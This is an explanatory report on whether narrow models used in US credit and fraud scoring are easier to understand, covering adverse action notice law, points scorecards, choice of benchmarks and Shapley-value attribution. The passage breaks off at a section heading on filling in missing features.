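# Are narrow AI models easier to understand? Evidence from credit and fraud scoring

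## What a narrow model is and what it means to understand one

Credit scoring estimates, from a person's financial record, how likely that person is to default on a loan. US lenders began automating it decades ago with fairly simple statistical formulas. More of them now use machine learning, in which a program works out the formula from past customers' records. Banks adopted the same methods even earlier to catch fraud. A credit or fraud model is narrow because its developers train it to make one kind of prediction, whereas a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can attempt almost any task a user can describe in words. Many people expect narrow models to be easier to understand. Credit is a good place to test this because US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, so someone has to identify those reasons.

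### One refused application

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked in the model risk department of the bank Wells Fargo, follow a credit card application from start to finish. The applicant and the 50,000 past customers whose records trained the model are simulated, but the spread of values for each feature (an input to the model) comes from real credit bureau data. The model has ten features: two measures of debt, two of the share of available credit in use, three of late payment, two of recent credit inquiries (lenders' requests to see someone's credit record when they apply for credit), and the age of the oldest account.

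The applicant had nothing past due, but had a shorter credit history than average and three inquiries in the past year. The model, a small neural network, used the ten numbers to calculate a probability of 0.294 that the account would default within 18 months. The team had set the cut-off at 0.25, so the application was rejected.

To find the reasons, they compared the refused applicant with a much safer reference applicant, whose probability of default was 0.016, and divided the difference among the ten features. They measured the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, which many credit models use to add up evidence. The refused applicant's log-odds were −0.876 and the reference applicant's were −4.117, a gap of 3.241. The age of the oldest account made up 1.928 of the gap, about 60%, and inquiries in the past year made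 up 1.010, about 31%. A letter based on these figures would give a short credit history and too many recent inquiries as the principal reasons.

Lenders often do more than apply a single cut-off to a score. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit developed in discussion with several large US banks, gives the example of a lender that approves everyone who scores 700 or more, refuses everyone below 600 and reviews those in between more closely. Understanding such a lender's decisions requires understanding how it uses the score, as well as the model that produces it.

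### What "narrow" can mean

The model in this example is narrow in at least five ways. It has one task and one output, a probability. It takes a fixed list of named features. The bank can check the predictions because it will find out within 18 months whether its customers default. The model is also small. Someone who calls a model narrow might mean any of these properties, and they are easy to confuse because the card model has all five.

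Models with narrow tasks are often large or use inputs that mean little individually. FinRegLab defines narrow AI by task alone, and its examples are underwriting models, spell checkers and image recognition. An image recognizer may well have a single task, but its raw inputs are pixels, and no single pixel would make sense as a reason in a letter explaining a decision. Even within lending, models with the same task vary in size. Some underwriting models use dozens of features and others use thousands (banks tend to prefer shorter lists than nonbank lenders do), and XGBoost, a popular program for building such models, can chain together thousands of decision trees to produce one number. Outside lending, a narrow task can call for even more breadth. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report arguing that advanced AI could take the form of many bounded services, uses machine translation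 as an example of a well-defined task that benefits from very broad knowledge of the world.

A lender can also check only some of its predictions against outcomes, because it normally sees repayment only on the accounts it opens. If it turns down an applicant who would have repaid, it usually never learns of the mistake. The letters go to these turned-down applicants, the same people whose predictions the lender usually can't check.

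So the safest definition of a narrow model is one trained to make a single kind of prediction. Some models also have named features, checkable outcomes or a small size, but these aren't part of the definition. Any of them might help people understand a model more than its narrowness does.

### Three kinds of model

**Logistic regression** is the traditional method. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds of default:

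$$f(x) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_Kx_K$$

If $x_1$ is the number of recent inquiries, one more inquiry adds $b_1$ to an applicant's log-odds, whatever the rest of the record looks like. The difference in log-odds between a refused applicant and an approved one is therefore a sum in which feature $k$ contributes $b_k$ times the difference in that feature. Lenders commonly sort each feature into bands first and give each band a fixed value. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that using 85% of one's credit limit then gets the same value in a spotless fifteen-year record as in a two-year record with recent missed payments. Developers can follow this arithmetic easily without understanding everything about the model. FinRegLab describes developers who have four overlapping measures of an applicant's largest credit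 limit and keep two, without really knowing what separate risk each of the two captures.

**Boosted trees** are built from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that sorts applicants into groups and gives each group a number. A single tree is crude, so boosting adds trees one at a time, each built to correct the errors that remain, and the final output is the sum over all the trees. Because a later question can depend on the answer to an earlier one, the effect of a feature can vary with the rest of the record. For example, a recent missed payment may count for much less on a card the applicant hardly uses than on one in constant use. An effect can also change direction. People who use a moderate share of their credit may be safer than both people close to their limits and people who almost never borrow.

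**Neural networks** calculate in layers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the features and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The units in the next layer do the same to those results. The intermediate results are called latent features, and they have no names. The network in the card example has three such layers, of 35, 15 and 5 units. An ordinary network of that shape with ten inputs has 1,011 adjustable numbers, compared with 11 for a logistic regression on the same features. Nobody could find the reasons for the refusal by reading about a thousand numbers, so Nair and colleagues needed a separate calculation to get them.

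It is tempting to blame size for the difficulty, but it begins much earlier. Nair and colleagues show this with a formula that has only two features, called $u$ and $v$ here:

$$\text{log-odds} = a + p\,u + q\,v + r\,uv$$

Anyone can read this formula in full. But when two applicants differ in both features, the change in the last term comes from both together, and the formula doesn't determine how much to attribute to each, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing it. A large boosted-tree model or neural network can contain many such shared effects, so any list of reasons it produces will depend partly on the rule.

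### Four tests of understanding

A common definition of interpretability, which *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a review from 2021, adopts from the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, is "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". That leaves open which human, and what there is to explain. The review itself notes that only advanced technical staff can follow some of the models that their designers call interpretable, while business and legal colleagues could probably read others directly. For the operator, meaning the people at the lender who run the model and answer for it, understanding comes down to four abilities that can be tested separately:

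1. naming what drove one decision;
2. saying how the output changes when an input changes;
3. describing the model's behavior across all applicants;
4. predicting where the model will fail.

The list is similar to one by Jung and Bracke (2019), of the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. They sorted the kinds of explanation people ask for as part of a study of a model of default on 6 million UK mortgages. Their list includes a fifth type, comparison with a simpler model, which is useful mainly for describing overall behavior.

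An operator can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the card example, the age of the oldest account was the largest driver by a wide margin. But the applicant missed the cut-off, a probability of 0.25 or −1.099 in log-odds, by only 0.223 in log-odds. Three inquiries contributed 1.010, or about 0.34 each if the effect is roughly linear, as the team's plots suggest. One inquiry fewer would probably have lowered the probability to about 0.23, and the bank would have approved the card. The letter's first reason therefore explains fairly well why this applicant looked riskier than the reference applicant, but it is a poor guide to the smallest change that would have led to approval.

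The factors identified as driving a score also depend on which applicants are used for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, this applicant scored worse mainly because of the delinquency. The model and the applicant stayed the same, but the main reason became credit use when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

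Overall behavior is the easiest of the four to describe, at least roughly. Jung and Bracke averaged thousands of single-case explanations and found that their machine learning model and a simple linear one had mostly the same main drivers, with the age of the mortgage ranked first in both. But *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind that work, reports that explanations varied significantly between groups of loans. An operator who knows the average drivers may therefore still give a particular borrower the wrong reason for their score.

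Predicting failure is the hardest test of understanding a model. Jung and Bracke ask what their model would do with a mortgage rate of 10%, which lay outside the range they had plotted. They could predict the linear model's output by extending its line, but the only way to find out what the machine learning model would do is to run it. Even the linear model's readable formula doesn't show whether borrowers at 10% would really default as often as the model predicts. FinRegLab warns that any scoring model can deteriorate quickly in unusual times such as a pandemic.

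### What the advocates of narrow AI claim

Many people expect narrow systems to be easier to understand. Drexler and the physicist Anthony Aguirre make two of the fuller arguments for building narrow AI in place of general AI, but they mostly defend a different claim, that people can control such systems.

Drexler writes of the insides of systems built by deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "Opacity is the norm, and interpretability is the exception." He claims that bounded systems are functionally transparent, meaning that we can know from the outside what information they have and what they can do. A system's outputs will not contain information that was missing from its inputs, in training and in use, unless the system can infer it from the rest. It will also lack abilities far from its task, such as proving theorems if it was built for vision. He ​argues that developers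 can also limit a system's size or control what it retains between tasks without insight into its internal representations.

For the refused card, knowing the model's ten features lets the bank rule out many possible reasons. Salary, for example, is not among the features, so it could have affected the score only through other features that reveal it. But the bank also needs to rank the ten features to write the letter, and it can't do that from the list alone.

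Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025) comes nearer to a claim about understanding. It describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so by this description a narrow system has low generality. Aguirre wants developers to stop short of the full combination and build "Tool AI", which he defines by whether people can control it. One of his examples, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, is the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which he calls "narrow and very controllable". AlphaGo chose its moves with deep neural networks, so he can hardly mean that people could see why it chose them.

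Aguirre also proposes joining AI components and ordinary software into larger systems that work "in ways that humans can monitor and understand". In a footnote he calls this approach, including Drexler's version, "modular, interpretable AI", which is more than Drexler claims. Aguirre's claim is also about the whole system, since he allows that some of the components might be black boxes, and a credit model would be one component.

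Lending specialists, who have to produce the explanations, tend to be more guarded. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), which draws on interviews with industry leaders, regulators and consumer advocates, warns that the complexity that makes underwriting models accurate can also make it harder to tell how a model assessed a particular applicant, even though each model does only one job.

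## What the law requires a lender to say when it refuses credit

Two federal laws shape the letter a US lender sends to a refused applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and gives refused applicants a right to the lender's reasons, so the lender must work out why its model scored an applicant badly. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when a lender relies on a credit bureau's records.

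Under ECOA, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. According to the text of the act on OpenJurist, the lender can send written reasons to everyone it refuses, or it can tell them that they have 60 days to ask for reasons and then answer within 30 days of a request. Either way, the statement must contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". An adverse action can be a refusal or certain unfavorable changes to a customer's existing credit.

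The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, sets out the detailed requirements in Regulation B. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes a key passage, under which a lender can't satisfy the rule by telling applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender that uses a black-box model therefore has to find out which factors lowered an applicant's score.

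### What counts as an accurate reason

The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9* explains how to apply this part of the regulation. Under its comments on section 1002.9(b)(2), a lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, so the bank in the card example could not cite low income, which its model didn't use. The lender must disclose the real reason even when the applicant may not see why it matters. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile".

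Regulation B includes sample letters with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. Lenders can use the checklist, but if the true reason is not on the list, ticking the closest item is not enough. For example, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a lender that accepts references from banks but not from finance companies should cite "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

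The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. But the comments don't set a threshold at which a factor becomes principal, or require a particular number of reasons. They say only that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. This guidance is easier to follow when a refusal has two dominant causes, as in the card example, than when a model has hundreds of features and the refusal rests on many small effects.

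Lenders can also choose how to pick the reasons. Under the comments, they may compare the refused applicant with applicants who narrowly passed or with all applicants, among other methods. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation showed that changing the comparison group can change the main reason. Two lenders could therefore run the same model, refuse the same person and lawfully give different reasons.

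Under one of the comments, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A letter can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Most people could guess that. But using more credit can either help or hurt an application, so an applicant whose letter cites only "credit utilization" might not know whether to borrow less or more.

The reasons a lender gives must explain its decision, which may involve more than the score. If the lender described earlier, with cut-offs at 600 and 700, refuses someone who scores 580, the reasons must come from the scoring model. If a loan officer reviews an applicant who scores 650 and refuses, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review. If a fixed rule refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender must name the bankruptcy. A lender could understand its model perfectly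 and still send the wrong reasons if it lost track of which step produced the refusal.

### The second set of reasons

When a lender bases a refusal even partly on a credit bureau's report, the FCRA requires additional disclosures. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to lenders, lists them in *Adverse Action Notices and Disclosures*. The lender must identify the bureau, explain that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it, and tell the applicant they have the right to get a copy of the report and dispute its contents.

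If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The CFPB comments state explicitly that disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA's requirement to give the reasons for the refusal, though the two lists can look alike and may appear in the same letter. Suppose a lender uses a bureau's score in its own model, along with the applicant's income and the size of the loan. The key factors might be late payments and a short credit history, even though the lender refused mainly because the loan was too large for the applicant's income. The applicant needs to know the lender's main reason to understand the refusal, and only the lender can provide it.

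### What the reasons are for

Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the duty's purposes through the legislative history and later legal scholarship. The first purpose rests on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they have to explain themselves. This works only if the reasons are true. Otherwise a lender that refused someone because of race could blame a short credit history.

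Notices also help people correct errors. If a letter cites missed payments but the applicant paid on time, the applicant can get the bureau's report and dispute the error. The remaining purpose is to teach applicants where they fell short so they can improve their chances next time.

These purposes can favor different reasons even when all the possible reasons are accurate. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The method that the Wells Fargo team used for the card application splits the shared effect equally, assigning 2 each to credit history and credit use. A letter with room for two reasons would therefore name the delinquency and the inquiries.

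But correcting the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the bureau had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would not learn from the letter that it was worth checking.

Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone can also fail. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for an applicant. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would count in this ranking. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice give grounds for questioning a method but don't supply a rule to replace it. The comments don't supply one either, because their accuracy requirement depends on the meaning of "principal", which they leave open.

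### Which kinds of understanding the law demands

The notice rules clearly require the first of the four tests of understanding, naming what drove one decision. But the lender only has to identify the main factors, not how much each one counted, and the applicant can't easily check the list without seeing the model. A later section covers whether supervisors check it.

The rules don't require a lender to say how the output changes when an input changes, or even in which direction. So the lender doesn't have to tell applicants what would have got them approved, which doesn't fit well with the aim of educating them. For example, it can lawfully send the card applicant a letter that leaves out that one fewer inquiry would probably have been enough.

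A lender also doesn't have to describe its model's behavior across all applicants to write these letters, since each letter concerns one decision. Until 2026, another part of Regulation B came closer to requiring this. Under the effects test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, such as women or a racial minority. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need and that no less unequal practice could reasonably meet that need as well. Lenders therefore had a strong reason to study how their models treated whole groups and whether another model would do as well. But they could do much of this by comparing approval rates, without knowing why the model produced them.

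The notice rules don't require a lender to predict where its model will fail. If the model were badly wrong about an applicant, the letter would still be lawful as long as the lender named the factors behind the wrong score. Supervisors' guidance on model risk management sets separate expectations for banks about testing their models.

### The position in late 2026

Lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit, even though the CFPB has withdrawn two circulars about that duty. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

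The withdrawal removed no legal requirements, because circulars are statements of policy that impose none on outside parties, as the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains. The act, the regulation and the official comments make no exception for complex models, and the warning against ticking the nearest item on the form is still in the regulation. But lenders no longer have a plain statement from the regulator that using a complex model does not excuse them from these requirements.

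Some in the industry believe that the CFPB has since restored the withdrawn 2022 circular. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade publication, describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 with much the same content. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page lists no such circular, although the page consists mainly of press releases and reports. Without confirmation from the agency, lenders would do better to rely on the regulation, which already contains the duty.

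On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule, effective July 21, that removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under the new text, ECOA does not provide for such a test. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, including by deliberately choosing neutral-looking criteria as stand-ins for a protected characteristic. State laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, may still make lenders liable for unequal effects.

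The rule left the notice requirements unchanged. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the rule, lists adverse action notices among the untouched provisions in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Shanklin and colleagues read the original argument for notices as aimed mainly at intentional discrimination, which remains illegal, so that argument still applies. But Regulation B now gives lenders less reason to examine how a model treats different groups. The notices can't replace that examination, because each applicant sees only their own, and no single notice would show that a model refuses one group far more often than another.

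Courts may still restore the effects test. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026 but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

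### The European contrast

European Union law approaches the same problem through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, in case C-634/21. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to lend. The rules can therefore apply to a scoring company even when the lender is the one that refuses the loan.

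In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. That is the second test of understanding, and US lenders don't have to include this information in their letters. A company that objects that an explanation would expose trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

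The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for those used to detect financial fraud. It requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for their users, such as lenders, to interpret the output. The act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

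## How a points scorecard produces its reasons

The points scorecard is the traditional credit model and the easiest for a lender to read, so if people can fully understand any narrow model, it should be this one. It is a logistic regression rewritten as a table. The table divides each feature into bands and gives each band a fixed number of points, and an applicant's score is the total. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), a survey of software for building such models, notes that a person can easily work out the score by hand.

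### From past loans to points

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) examines whether models such as scorecards count as AI under EU law. For the study, Poretschkin and a colleague at Germany's Fraunhofer research organization built two scorecards using public data on 150,000 borrowers, 30% of whom they set aside for testing. They counted anyone who fell more than 90 days behind as a defaulter. An algorithm chose the bands and features for one card, while the researchers chose them by hand for the other.

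The developer starts by cutting each feature into bands. By convention, each band should hold at least 5% of borrowers, including some who repaid and some who defaulted. The developer then gives each band a **weight of evidence**, which measures how much safer or riskier its members are than borrowers in general. If $g$ borrowers in a band repaid and $b$ defaulted, out of $G$ and $B$ in the whole sample, then

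$$\text{weight of evidence} = \ln\frac{g/G}{b/B} = \ln\frac{g}{b} - \ln\frac{G}{B}$$

The right-hand side is the band's log-odds of repayment minus the log-odds for everyone. Scorecards usually reverse the sign of the log-odds of default so that higher numbers mean lower risk. A band with a weight of zero carries average risk. In the Fraunhofer data, 13,386 borrowers with monthly incomes of 9,900 or more repaid and 613 defaulted, a ratio of about 21.8 to 1. The ratio for the whole sample was about 14 to 1, so the weight of evidence for this band is the logarithm of 21.8/14, or about 0.45.

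Developers usually also want the weights to move in one direction from band to band, so that a higher income never counts against an applicant. But when the researchers first cut income into bands of roughly equal size, the lowest band had a weight of −0.30 and the next had −0.34, which made the slightly better-off group look riskier. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, derive a standard error for these weights. By their formula, the difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. In the bands the researchers finally drew by hand, the weights rise steadily with income.

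The developer can't simply add up the weights, because features overlap. Someone who has been 90 days late has often been 30 days late at some other time, and adding both weights in full would count much of the same evidence twice. So the developer fits a logistic regression to the weights of evidence instead of the raw features, which gives each feature $k$ a coefficient $c_k$.

If the features carried no overlapping information, each coefficient would be close to 1. The points on the handmade card imply coefficients of about 0.4 to 0.55 for its three late-payment features, so the card gives each one roughly half the weight it would have alone.

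The last step is to change the scale. Log-odds are awkward to read, so the developer decides how many points should double the odds of repayment. The Fraunhofer researchers chose 20. Doubling the odds adds $\ln 2$, or 0.693, to the log-odds, so one unit of log-odds is worth 20/0.693, or about 28.9 points, and

$$\text{points for a band} \approx 28.9 \times c_k \times \text{weight of evidence}$$

For people using 60% to 90% of their available credit, the weight of evidence is −0.774 and the coefficient is about 0.67, which gives −15 points. An offset of 600 shifts everyone's score equally and so has no effect on the reasons. Apart from that constant, this is the whole of the handmade card:

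| Feature | Points for each band |
|---|---|
| Share of available credit in use | up to 10%: 26; 10–30%: 16; 30–60%: 0; 60–90%: −15; over 90%: −27 |
| Times 30–59 days late | none: 8; one: −14; two or more: −29 |
| Times 60–89 days late | none: 3; one or more: −25 |
| Times 90 or more days late | none: 6; one or more: −35 |
| Real estate loans | none: −3; one or two: 3; three: −1; four or more: −8 |
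| Monthly income | not given: 2; up to 3,000: −3; 3,000–5,000: −2; 5,000–7,000: 0; 7,000–10,000: 2; over 10,000: 5 |

An operator can answer many questions from this table without running the model. Cutting credit use from 70% to 25% adds 31 points and nearly triples an applicant's estimated odds of repayment, whatever the rest of their record looks like. There is no gain in points for going from 59% to 35%. Applicants lose points for having no real estate loans and also for having four.

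### Three benchmarks for choosing reasons

The table shows how many points an applicant gets for each feature, but not whether that number is low. A score of −2 for income is a disadvantage only relative to an applicant who got more. To choose reasons, a lender therefore needs a benchmark for each feature. The lender subtracts the applicant's points from each benchmark and reports the features with the largest shortfalls.

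The CFPB's comments give two benchmarks for each feature: the average points among applicants at or just above the cut-off, and the average among all applicants. Some lenders use a third benchmark, the maximum points available on each feature, in a method known as points below maximum. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues (2021), who work for the credit bureau Equifax, call this method an industry standard in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*.

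In this invented example, a scorecard has three features and a refused applicant has 70 points in total. The table shows each benchmark, with the applicant's shortfall in brackets.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average near the cut-off | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilization | 20 | 45 (25) | 50 (30) | 75 (55) |
| Delinquency | 40 | 60 (20) | 75 (35) | 105 (65) |
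| Length of history | 10 | 15 (5) | 35 (25) | 90 (80) |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, the applicant did worst on utilization, then delinquency, then length of history. Compared with the maximum points, the order is reversed. Compared with the figures given here for all applicants, delinquency comes first.

Length of history moves from last to first because most people near the cut-off also have short histories. They average only 15 of the 90 points available for it, so a short history hardly distinguishes the refused applicant from those who were approved, but it accounts for much of the gap between the applicant's score and a perfect one. An applicant who wants to know why others were approved would probably find the near-cut-off comparison most useful.

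With three features, a letter could list them all, and the benchmark would change only their order. Real scorecards usually have more features. The Federal Reserve built a scoring model for research that used 19 credit characteristics. A letter based on a model of that size would normally give about four reasons, so the benchmark could determine which features the applicant hears about.

FinRegLab explains that a lender that uses the maximum doesn't have to adjust its method whenever it moves its cut-off in response to the economy or competitors. Under the near-cut-off method, raising the cut-off changes who counts as having narrowly passed, so the averages change and the same record may produce different reasons. But using the maximum makes features with a wide range of points more likely to be given as reasons. On the Fraunhofer card, an applicant can fall at most 8 points short of the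 maximum on income, but up to 53 points short on credit use. Income could be the top reason only for someone with a nearly perfect record on everything else, who would be unlikely to be refused.

Its legal position is also less secure than its popularity suggests. In its comments, the CFPB accepts other methods if they produce results "substantially similar" to those of either named benchmark, but it doesn't specify how similar. A lender whose scorecard behaved like the invented one would have trouble showing that a list in reverse order qualifies. On another scorecard the methods might nearly always agree, which the lender can check by running them on its own applicants.

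Reasons supplied with general-purpose credit scores are measured from the top. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, a consumer guide from the company behind FICO scores, explains that people with very high scores still receive negative reason codes, generally for features on which they fell just short of the maximum points. In an example from VantageScore's *Did You Know*, someone who scores 825 out of a possible 850 is told why they didn't earn the last 25 points. Such codes explain why a score isn't higher, which may differ from why a lender refused credit. The choice of benchmark can therefore add to the differences between a bureau's key factors and the lender's own reasons.

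With boosted trees and neural networks, too, lenders have to pick a reference group before they can calculate any reasons.

### What the points leave unexplained

A scorecard shows exactly how many points a feature contributed, but that number can be partly arbitrary. Suppose a card contains two identical features, and a past delinquency lowers an applicant's score by 40 points across the two. The developer could put all 40 points on one copy or 20 on each, and every applicant would get the same score. If recent inquiries lower the score by 30 points, delinquency is the main reason when one copy carries all 40 points, but inquiries are the main reason when the 40 points are split. Sudjianto and Burakov use duplicate features in their 2026 paper to show that there is no natural way to assign shared information to one feature or the other, because whichever copy is counted first gets all the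 credit.

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, so the data favor one way of dividing the weight between them, though sometimes only weakly. McBurnett and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 30 features from Equifax's credit records. Two of the features had no statistically significant effect, and a third had an effect in the opposite direction from the one expected. The team was promoting Equifax's own neural network and had chosen the features for that network, which put logistic regression at a disadvantage. A scorecard developer would probably have dropped all three features. But dropping a feature only moves the problem, because the remaining features absorb whatever it shared with them.

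Developers try to avoid the problem by choosing features that overlap as little as possible. FinRegLab, writing with its working group of large banks, says this is difficult in credit because traditional inputs are often strongly correlated. In its example of the four overlapping credit-limit measures, one covers bank cards, including those on which the applicant is only an authorized user of someone else's account. Another covers only bank cards for which the applicant is liable. Developers who keep only the second may not know when the first would have predicted better.

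This admission is notable because these banks have had decades to study traditional scorecards. They add that developers usually document the features they include thoroughly but not the ones they leave out, and that they seldom evaluate more than a few alternative models. The banks think people may overlook these weaknesses because the methods are familiar. They have some interest in making this point, since the document is about adopting machine learning and the comparison makes newer models look less opaque, but the Fraunhofer cards support it.

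On the test data, the automated card had an 85.2% chance of ranking a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen defaulter, and the handmade card had an 85.0% chance. The cards shared five features. For the sixth, the automated card used the debt ratio, which compares debt payments and living costs with income, and the handmade card used the number of real estate loans. An applicant with a high debt ratio would fall 13 points below the maximum on the automated card and might see the ratio listed as a reason. A lender using the handmade card couldn't lawfully list it, because that card doesn't score it. The cards' accuracy is too similar to give much reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

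Even an undisputed row can be hard to explain. On both Poretschkin cards, an applicant whose income is missing gets more points than one who reports a low income. The operator can see this at once and confirm that borrowers with missing incomes defaulted less often in the past. But the table doesn't show who these borrowers are or why they repaid, so the operator has no good way to tell whether the pattern will last.

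Some developers divide applicants into segments and build a separate scorecard for each, so that a feature can count differently for different kinds of applicant. A single table then no longer covers every applicant. FinRegLab reports that most such models have fewer than a dozen segments. An applicant who moves from one segment to another may lose points on a feature that hasn't changed, and the operator has to compare two scorecards to see why.

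These problems concern how the points were set. Once the lender has fixed the card and the benchmark, it can fully account for any score. In the invented example, the shortfalls of 25, 20 and 5 against people who narrowly passed add up to 50, the gap between the applicant's 70 points and that group's average of 120. The points for one feature don't depend on any other, so there is no joint effect to divide between them, and anyone who repeats the subtraction will get the same reasons. Some newer additive models keep much of this arithmetic while allowing more flexible effects. With an ordinary boosted-tree model or neural network, the lender has no table of points and must calculate each feature's share separately for every refused applicant.

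## How reasons are calculated for boosted trees and neural networks

In a boosted-tree model or a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on anything else in the record, so a table of points for each feature cannot show it. A table of scores for every combination of features would be long, since ten features with only two bands each make 1,024 combinations, and it would not give the reasons for any score. To give reasons when features affect the score together, the lender has to decide how much of their combined effect to attribute to each one.

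### Dividing a shared effect

Take an invented model with two features, credit use and recent missed payments, that gives these log-odds of default:

| | No missed payments | Recent missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low credit use | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| High credit use | −3.0 | −0.5 |

The lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 0.25, or about −1.1 in log-odds, so it refuses only people with both problems. Their log-odds are 3.0 higher than those of someone with neither. The lender can divide this difference between the two features by starting from the applicant with neither problem and changing one feature at a time. Either order is arithmetically correct, but the amounts differ. If it changes missed payments first, they add 1.0 and credit use then adds 2.0. If it changes credit use first, credit use adds 0.5 and missed payments then add 2.5.

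Nair and colleagues average the results from the two orders. Missed payments get (1.0 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75 and credit use gets (2.0 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, which add up to 3.0. The calculation uses only the four scores, so it works the same way whatever is inside the model.

With more features, the rule is to average over every order in which they could switch. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from a cooperative game among the players. For a model with $K$ features, the Shapley value of feature $k$ is

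$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,K\}\setminus\{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a set of features that have already switched, $|S|$ is the number of features in it, and $v(S)$ is the model's output after they switch. The bracket is the change in output when $k$ switches next. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $k$. With three features, for example, $k$ switches first in a third of the orders and last in another third.

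The rule is appealing partly because it has been proved to be the only one with all four properties listed in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022). The shares add up to the whole difference. Features that always have the same effect get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the output gets nothing. If a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two models.

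But the proof applies only after someone has defined $v(S)$, and a credit model can't score an application with half its features missing, so they must choose how to fill in the missing values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), a paper from Google, compared several ways to do this and found that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

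### What stands in for a missing feature

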